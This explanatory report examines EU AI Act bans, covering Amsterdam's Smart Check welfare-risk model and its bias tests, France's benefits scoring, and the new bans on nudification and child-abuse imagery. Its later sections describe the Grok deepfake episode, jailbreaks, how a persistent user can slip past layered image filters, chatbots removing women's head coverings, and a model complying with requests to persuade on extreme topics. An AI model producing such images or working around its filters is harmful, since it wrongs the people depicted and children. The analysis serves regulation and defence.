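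The city decided that a fair model would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For each group, it divided the number of wrongly flagged people by the total number of applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share and compares it with three other measures. The table gives the results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
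|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure because it seemed to reflect the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

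A model that is fair by the city's measure can still be unfair by another. The figures in the table imply that staff considered about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. That leaves 53% and 40.3% who did not need it. If the city had managed to wrongly flag 13.7% of all applicants in both groups, the rates among people who did not need investigating would have been:

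Dutch: 13.7 ÷ 53.0 = 25.9%

Non-Dutch: 13.7 ÷ 40.3 = 34.0%

A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. An honest applicant would probably care more about this likelihood than about the measure the city chose. The two measures can agree only if the groups have the same share of cases worth investigating, or if the model never wrongly flags anyone.

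Biased judgements by staff could partly explain the difference between 47% and 60%. None of the four measures can detect this, because the first only counts flags and the other three treat those judgements as correct.

### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. These differences arose even though the model did not use nationality or gender, because it used other fields related to them.

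The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose staff had judged 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants worth investigating. The city could count each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 non-Western cases as 0.83, so that both groups had the equivalent of 50 cases worth investigating. For applicants whom staff had cleared, it would swap the weights, counting each Western case as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25. The weighted data would then show no link between nationality and risk, so the model would be less likely to use other fields as a substitute for nationality.

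As with proxies in credit scores, this requires sensitive data that is never given to the model. A city that deleted people's nationality to protect their privacy could not find the bias or correct it this way.

On the test data, the corrected model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the existing difference between parents and people without children grew. The city missed the second problem because it had not tested for it, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

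Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every such subgroup soon becomes impractical. Six characteristics with two values each, such as man or woman and parent or not, make 64 combinations. The city's later pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, an average of about 25 per combination, which is too few to measure error rates reliably.

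### The pilot in 2023

In spring and summer 2023, the city used the reweighted model on real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model on test data | About equal | Men |
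| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model had developed the same tendencies as the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. It also flagged more people than they had, and its flags were barely more likely to be correct. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which the unrealistic mix of training cases would explain. The city could have raised it, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

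Chance may have played some part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, at 20% and 24.4%, the same 22% relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size can detect a large bias, but it can't reliably confirm that a model is fair.

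The City of Amsterdam describes the pilot more favourably than the journalists do. Its evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because the city's goal was to reduce the proportion of false positives. If the model flags more people, more of them can face a needless investigation even if that proportion falls slightly. The journalists' account is more useful to applicants, who bear the consequences of each mistake.

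In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, which it had made a condition for continuing. The project manager had wanted another year of testing. The city council, which had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

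Caseworkers went back to selecting applicants, though the city's own test had found them to be biased. Stopping the model was still reasonable, since it had shown no clear advantage that would justify its risks. But the city still had a known problem with staff bias, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff.

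### Testing Smart Check against the social scoring ban

Smart Check ended before the ban in point (c) began to apply in February 2025, so the city could not have broken it. If the city restarted the system today, it would have to consider each of the ban's conditions.

The first condition is the use of an AI system. Smart Check would meet it because it learned its rules from data, and the city would be both provider and deployer. Simpler systems may not meet this condition. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, chose students for home visits using a profile based partly on their type of education and the distance to their parents' home. Amnesty International Nederland notes that people wrote the profile's rules, so it's unclear whether the Act would cover it.

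The system must also evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Smart Check would probably meet the time condition, even though it scored each application only once, because it used records of past benefits and addresses, which build up over years. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the condition mainly excludes one-off ratings that use data from a single, isolated context. Smart Check's score also reflected income and assets, which are personal characteristics in the Commission's broad sense.

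The score must also lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, or be capable of doing so. Being investigated seems to count, since one of the Commission's examples of a banned practice is a tax authority that uses unrelated data to select people for inspection. A welfare investigation can also be detrimental in itself if it delays money that someone needs for rent.

A flag did not automatically lead to an investigation. An employee first checked whether the application deserved one and, if not, sent it back for normal processing, so some wrongly flagged people may have experienced only a short delay. This is a good safeguard, but it doesn't take the system outside the ban, because the score still largely determined whose applications received the extra check.

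### Did the data come from a related context?

Smart Check does fairly well on the context test. Income and assets help determine whether someone is entitled to welfare, and the department already holds records of earlier benefits. Housing is relevant too, because a person who shares a home may also share expenses or income. The number of addresses on file is harder to defend. It may predict mistakes in an application, but frequent moves are not a reason to refuse someone a benefit.

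Other welfare systems have used data that would be much harder to defend. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a system that scored people in a large European city partly on their mental health history, relationships and languages. The Danish benefits agency has used travel history and information about relatives, according to Amnesty International Nederland. The Commission's example of a banned welfare score uses the nationality of a person's spouse, and the person's internet connection, social media activity and performance at work.

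Amnesty International Nederland would apply the context test more strictly. It argues that data lose their connection to the original context when agencies pool them to look for possible offenders. This argument is strong against SyRI, which combined records from many parts of people's lives, but weaker against Smart Check, because a city has to consult the population register to establish where people live. Taken literally, the argument could prevent an agency from checking an applicant's address.

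### The arguments for and against a ban

If the data came from related contexts, Smart Check could be banned only under the proportionality test. Amnesty International Nederland argues that a risk score is a social score whenever an authority uses it to select people without concrete suspicion. Amnesty also wants authorities to be required to prove that such a system is lawful, as they must under the Guidelines.

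The best argument for a ban is that the applicants' behaviour did not call for an investigation. Having received benefits before, or having lived at several addresses, is not misconduct. If an investigator visits someone's home because of these facts, it's hard to show that the visit is proportionate to anything the person did. The pilot strengthens this argument because the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding errors, so the city could hardly use better detection to justify the intrusion.

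Amsterdam, however, has to check whether applicants are entitled to welfare, and any method of choosing whom to check will burden some honest people. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which was fairer in one sense but much more intrusive overall. The Act also allows lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and the Guidelines allow fraud detection that uses relevant data. In its 2026 review, the European Commission classed an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefits as a high-risk use, not a banned one. This is weak evidence, because the Commission was sorting brief incident reports and did not examine the system's data or effects in detail.

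Smart Check as the city designed it was probably not a banned social score, because it had a legitimate purpose, mostly relevant data and several human checks. The pilot version would have been harder to defend, because it selected more people without finding a noticeably larger share of problems, which imposed a burden for little benefit. Laws against discrimination would still apply even if point (c) did not.

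### What error rates leave open

The tests measured how often the model disagreed with investigators and how these errors varied between groups. An authority applying point (c) could use both results. If a model wrongly flags one nationality twice as often as another, its user will struggle to justify the difference.

Even equal error rates would not show that the treatment was justified. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of every group, someone would still have to decide whether the city may needlessly flag about one applicant in seven, and whether a home visit is a reasonable response to a suspicious score. The Participation Council and the city disagreed about those questions before they had any test results, and better results would probably not have settled the dispute.

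Better figures would have helped answer the narrower question of whether the model was worth using at all. The city could have asked staff to check a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, which would have shown how many contained errors and how many of those the model missed. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two methods on the same applications.

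Outside checks were also imperfect, because data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records. Instead, the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings. A regulator with the power to demand the records could run the tests itself.

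Openness made these faults visible but did not prevent them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that people who answered a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority gave a similar warning about social scoring in general, that transparency alone cannot guarantee fair outcomes.

### France's family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses risk scores on a much larger scale. It serves households containing roughly half the population and scores them to decide whose payments to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, analysed older versions of the code in 2023. It found that a low income, unemployment, and working while receiving the allowance for disabled adults all raised a person's score.

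CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that, unlike Amsterdam, it had never audited its model for bias. Yet such a system might pass the context test as easily as Smart Check, since a benefits agency needs to know people's income and whether they receive a disability allowance. The objection is that the system checks people more often because they are poor or disabled. A list of permitted data fields would not reveal that, as with credit scores.

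In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the system before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. They relied on data protection law and the ban on discrimination, not on point (c), which did not yet apply. The case was still under way in June 2025. A ruling on those grounds could stop the system without deciding what counts as a social score.

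## The EU ban on nudification tools

EU lawmakers have added two bans to Article 5 that depend mainly on what an AI system produces. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The best-known targets are nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. These bans are easier to turn into technical controls than the bans on manipulation and social scoring, because authorities don't have to show that an app changed anyone's decision or caused significant harm.

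### The gap in the older bans

The European Commission looked for such gaps in its 2026 review, using 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. They came from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers them mostly from news stories. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30% of all the incidents (roughly 1,140) more closely, and about two-thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 already banned or perhaps ought to ban.

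The database contains only short summaries, so the Commission could not tell whether some of these incidents broke Article 5. This difficulty is to be expected when a ban depends on effects, because a news story about a pushy chatbot rarely establishes what the customer would have done otherwise. A story about a sexual deepfake usually covers who appears in it, what it shows and whether that person agreed.

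The Commission concluded that points (a) and (b) do not cover tools that make sexual deepfakes, because the tools do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. That seems right, because the person depicted makes no decision and the person who orders the deepfake knows what they are getting.

Tools for scams are different because the victim makes a decision, usually to send money. The Commission thinks points (a) and (b) may cover them if the financial harm is significant and plausibly results from the AI system, for instance from a deepfake of a family member. It wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" before proposing anything more. A voice-cloning scam that took €50 from each of 10,000 people would be a hard case because the total is large but few victims would be badly hurt.

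### Grok and the pressure for a ban

The review's data ended seven months before the episode that drew the most public attention to the problem. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), a German guide to the new ban, describes how users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, make sexual deepfakes in early 2026, some of them of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 190 a minute, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*. About 23,000 of them showed children. X restricted image editing on 14 January, but paying users could still use the tool.

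The Center extrapolated from a sample and counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised". For adults, the new ban applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would not cover many of the images that helped prompt it.

The European Parliament and Council adopted the ban in July as part of a law meant to simplify the AI Act. *The AI Omnibus*, a critique by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, accepts that the harms are severe but objects that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its bans. The objection has some merit, although a review under that procedure had also identified the gap by May.

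### Points (ba) and (bb)

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular material. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive. It applies regardless of consent, and even if the child depicted is not real.

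A provider breaks either ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban by offering a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes the material without significant technical modification, if that system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The bans therefore cover ordinary image generators and chatbots as well as specialised apps. A deployer breaks a ban only by using a system in order to make the material, so someone who gets a nude image by accident does not break it.

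For example, an online shop might offer a tool that shows customers in its swimwear. The tool is lawful if it never exposes intimate parts. But if customers can upload a colleague's photograph and reliably get a nude by choosing a transparent fabric, the provider needs safeguards, even though it intended the tool only for selling swimwear.

The law's explanatory introduction suggests that those safeguards could include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting certain uses, looking for patterns of abuse, and letting people report images. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2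 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so its reading of "adequate" may still change.

The law sets no acceptable failure rate. If an inspector tries 1,000 prohibited requests and gets no prohibited image, the true share of such requests that produce one could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If users made 100,000 such requests a day, the system might produce up to 300 prohibited images daily and still pass the test. But a failed test would be strong evidence against the provider, and anyone with an account could repeat the test. No comparable test exists for significant harm from a conversation.

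Legislators also had to decide how responsible a provider is when people bypass its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that providers with suitable safeguards should not be liable for misuse by others or for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. The final law only partly adopts this position. Providers must anticipate foreseeable tricks that need no significant technical modification, but a person who removes the safeguards from a downloadable model becomes responsible for the result, as Köver explains.

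### What the pixels show

| Condition | What the image reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic depiction (ba) | Nearly everything | How to treat a lifelike painting |
| Intimate parts or sexual activity (ba) | Nearly everything | Little, apart from blurred or partly covered bodies |
| Greater exposure than in the original (ba, for edits) | The difference, if the provider has both images | Whether the original was itself a fake |
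| Identifiable person (ba) | A face, a tattoo or a name badge | Whether the person exists and who could recognise them |
| No valid consent (ba) | Nothing | Whether the person agreed, freely, to this image |
| Child sexual abuse material (bb) | Apparent age and what the image shows | Sometimes true age, and whether national law allows an exception |
| Intended purpose or poor safeguards (ba, bb) | Very little | Advertising, design documents and test results |

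Point (bb) is the best suited to a classifier because the directive covers people who appear to be children as well as realistic images of children who don't exist. The other relevant context is mostly who is making the material. Police may need it for an investigation, and testers may need to check a model's safeguards, but both depend on a defence in national law. A company testing its own system may therefore need legal advice in each country where it tests.

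Point (ba) clearly lists the body parts it covers, which helps programmers but leaves out some kinds of exposure. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), the Guardian asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI to alter simulated portraits. Several removed the women's religious head coverings but refused some requests to remove dresses. Point (ba) doesn't apply to these images because hair is not on the list, although a woman who always covers her hair in public may find such a picture deeply humiliating. A filter would need information about what she considers private to protect her.

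### Filtering prompts and images

According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI checks image requests at two stages. Text classifiers try to block harmful requests before the model generates an image, and a reasoning model examines the finished image before the user sees it.

The first check takes little compute but is easy to evade, because users can describe what they want without sexual words or reach it through a series of small edits. It also produces false positives, for example when someone asks about "nude" lipstick. The second check is more useful for this ban because it examines the prohibited material itself. It cannot check sound, which point (ba) also covers, so a voice generator needs a separate filter.

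Two imperfect checks can work well together, but a persistent user can still get past both. If each check misses 10% of prohibited requests and their errors are independent, only 1% get through. Someone who tries 69 times would still have an even chance of getting at least one image. In practice the errors probably overlap, so fewer attempts would be enough. A provider therefore also needs to detect accounts that keep trying and suspend them early.

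Developers of nudity classifiers publish some error rates. Bumble, a dating app, has reported 98% accuracy for the program that blurs lewd photographs in its chats. The Commission's 2022 impact assessment of a proposed law on child abuse material cited a classifier from Thorn, a child protection organisation. At one setting, 99.9% of the images the classifier flagged were abuse material, and it found 80% of the abuse material in the test set.

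The 99.9% figure depends on how much abuse material the test set contained. If half of the images were abuse material, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the harmless ones. Suppose a provider uses it on a million generated images, of which 100 are abuse material. It would catch 80 and wrongly flag about 800, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

Such a classifier can still be good enough to block images. Eight hundred people would have to change their prompt or give up on a picture, but stopping 80 images of child abuse is well worth that small inconvenience. Mistakes by manipulation filters are rarely this minor, because interrupting someone's conversation about a divorce or a debt can itself do harm.

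### Matching known images

Matching programs turn an image into a short code called a hash and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known example, also recognises resized or slightly altered copies. The Commission's 2022 assessment put its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, which makes it the most accurate control in any of these cases.

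PhotoDNA achieves that accuracy because it only checks whether an image matches one in a database of known abuse images. A newly generated image has no match there, so PhotoDNA cannot catch most of what a generator makes. It can stop users from uploading known abuse images for editing, and developers can use it to remove such images from their training data.

*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), warns that banning the tools does not remove images already in circulation. Until 3 April 2028, an EU framework lets online services search for these images voluntarily. Adults can use StopNCII, which hashes their intimate images on their own devices and shares only the hashes with participating platforms. This helps once a victim knows an image exists, but others may have seen it by then.

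### Photographs of real people

A provider can't tell from a face whether the person consented, but it knows when a user has uploaded a photograph. The simplest safe rule is to assume that every uploaded photograph shows a real person who has not consented, and to refuse any edit that exposes more of them. The program can check for this by comparing the original with the result. The rule fits point (ba) closely, because the ban excludes edits that neither expose more of a person nor change the sexual activity shown, such as a new background or better contrast.

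Images made from text alone are harder to screen. A list of famous names would block requests for nude images of film stars but not of a classmate, whose name the provider would not recognize. The model might also generate a face that happens to resemble a real person. Checking every generated face against a database of real people would catch more cases, but would require a huge collection of biometric data, much of it about people who have never used the service.

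Refusing all nude images of real people also blocks lawful ones. An adult performer may want to retouch her own pictures, and a surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of an operation. The law allows both if the person consents. Most big AI companies will probably accept these false positives, since they lose little business by refusing. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that AI companies are moving away from lawful adult material anyway.

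A company whose system is intended to make intimate images of identifiable people can't simply refuse to make them. The law expects it to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. It could compare the uploaded photograph with a live selfie from the person shown, then ask that person to approve each image. This would stop most people who upload a stranger's picture.

But a matching selfie shows only that someone with that face was in front of the camera, not whether a violent partner was coercing them or whether they understood what they were approving. The user could also fake the selfie with another AI tool. As with age checks, the company would hold identity data that could leak. So even this ban depends partly on someone's state of mind, and a provider can only collect evidence about that or avoid the question by refusing the request.

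### App stores, search engines and payment firms

Many operators of nudification tools do not want to comply. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites associated with deepfake pornography or leaked and covertly taken images. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

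That figure covers much more than finished images. The sites hosted manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about one in 35 female members. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. These pages may contain no illegal image, so an image classifier would not flag them, although their purpose is obvious to any reader.

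Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU, which are difficult to fine. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) also points out that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the Act's two limits on fines, so an operator with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €70,000. This makes the companies that bring customers to these sites more important to enforcement.

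On the day the bans took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). It used the Digital Services Act, as it had against TikTok. It asked whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests do not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

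Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes a test using phone accounts set up for an invented 13-year-old boy. The accounts had access to 135 nudification apps and could download dozens of them whether or not parental controls were on. Together, the apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Totals that large almost certainly include general photo and video editors that most people install for other reasons, so they indicate how widely available nudification is but don't measure how often people use it.

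App stores can act against an app when the model's provider can't. If the app runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the provider can't see how the model is used, but the store can still check the app's name, description, age rating and reviews. The store can remove the app without judging individual images. Payment firms can cut off the operator's income, and search engines can stop sending visitors to the app.

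These measures have gaps. An operator can describe its app as a photo editor and leave the nudity out of the listing, so a store also has to test what the app does. Removal also didn't disable apps that were already installed, which kept working on the researchers' test devices. The image generation presumably runs on the operator's servers, where only the operator or its hosting company can switch it off.

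Advertising platforms have to deal with operators who return. In 2025, Meta sued the company behind the nudification app CrushAI, saying that it had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks to advertise on its platforms. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to have a legal duty to check whom they serve. They also want search engines to remove all results for a website once authorities have seized it, because 26 members of the Parliament still appeared in search results for sites that no longer existed.

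### Could the manipulation ban take the same form?

Legislators could rewrite point (a) to prohibit AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce threats, invented deadlines or appeals to guilt, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. An inspector could then pose as a customer in arrears, hold 500 conversations with a lender's chatbot and count the offending replies. Nobody would have to find out what real customers would otherwise have decided or whether they later fell into debt. Regulators could also easily pursue the companion apps with manipulative goodbyes.

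*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) describes a test like this. The researchers asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The researchers did not have to show that the models convinced anyone, because a company has little reason to let its model argue for child abuse at all.

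That approach works for arguments that are objectionable no matter who reads them, but most manipulation depends on facts outside the text, as with the loan chatbot's deadline. A ban on wording would also catch a villain's speech in a novel and a charity appeal that makes readers feel guilty. The significant-harm condition keeps many such texts outside the current ban. Without it, legislators would need a long list of exceptions, many of which would depend on purpose and context too.

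Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent wrongs them even if hardly anyone sees it. A guilt-inducing sentence usually wrongs nobody until someone uses it on a person, and the effect then depends on who that person is and what they know. An AI system's output is therefore good evidence of the wrong for deepfakes but poor evidence for manipulation. For the same reason, the nudification ban can be narrow enough to leave most speech unrestricted, while a ban on manipulative wording probably could not be.

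The rewritten ban would also miss much of the conduct that point (a) now covers. Google DeepMind's model shifted political opinions about as far with few manipulative cues as with many, and the dating studio deceived readers with ordinary affectionate messages from invented people. If the new version copied the rule for deployers, a lender would break it only by setting out to manipulate customers. The lender would no longer be in breach if its chatbot manipulated them by accident, however much they lost.

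Borrowing only the rule on safeguards would be better. Point (a) could still cover any manipulative technique that materially distorts behaviour. A provider would break it if controlled tests showed that its system did this foreseeably and reproducibly, and the provider had not taken adequate precautions. An authority could then rely on experiments with volunteers instead of tracing the harm to a particular customer. It would still need to decide how large an effect is too large, and experiments with thousands of people cost far more than testing an image generator.

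Legislators could add a short list of banned outputs that can be identified from their wording and a few known facts, such as a countdown that restarts when it reaches zero, a chatbot that denies being a machine, or a companion app that begs a child not to leave. These would be easy for inspectors to check, but companies would also learn exactly what to avoid. An app that had to stop begging could hint at "one more thing" instead, which works better and is much harder to define in a list.
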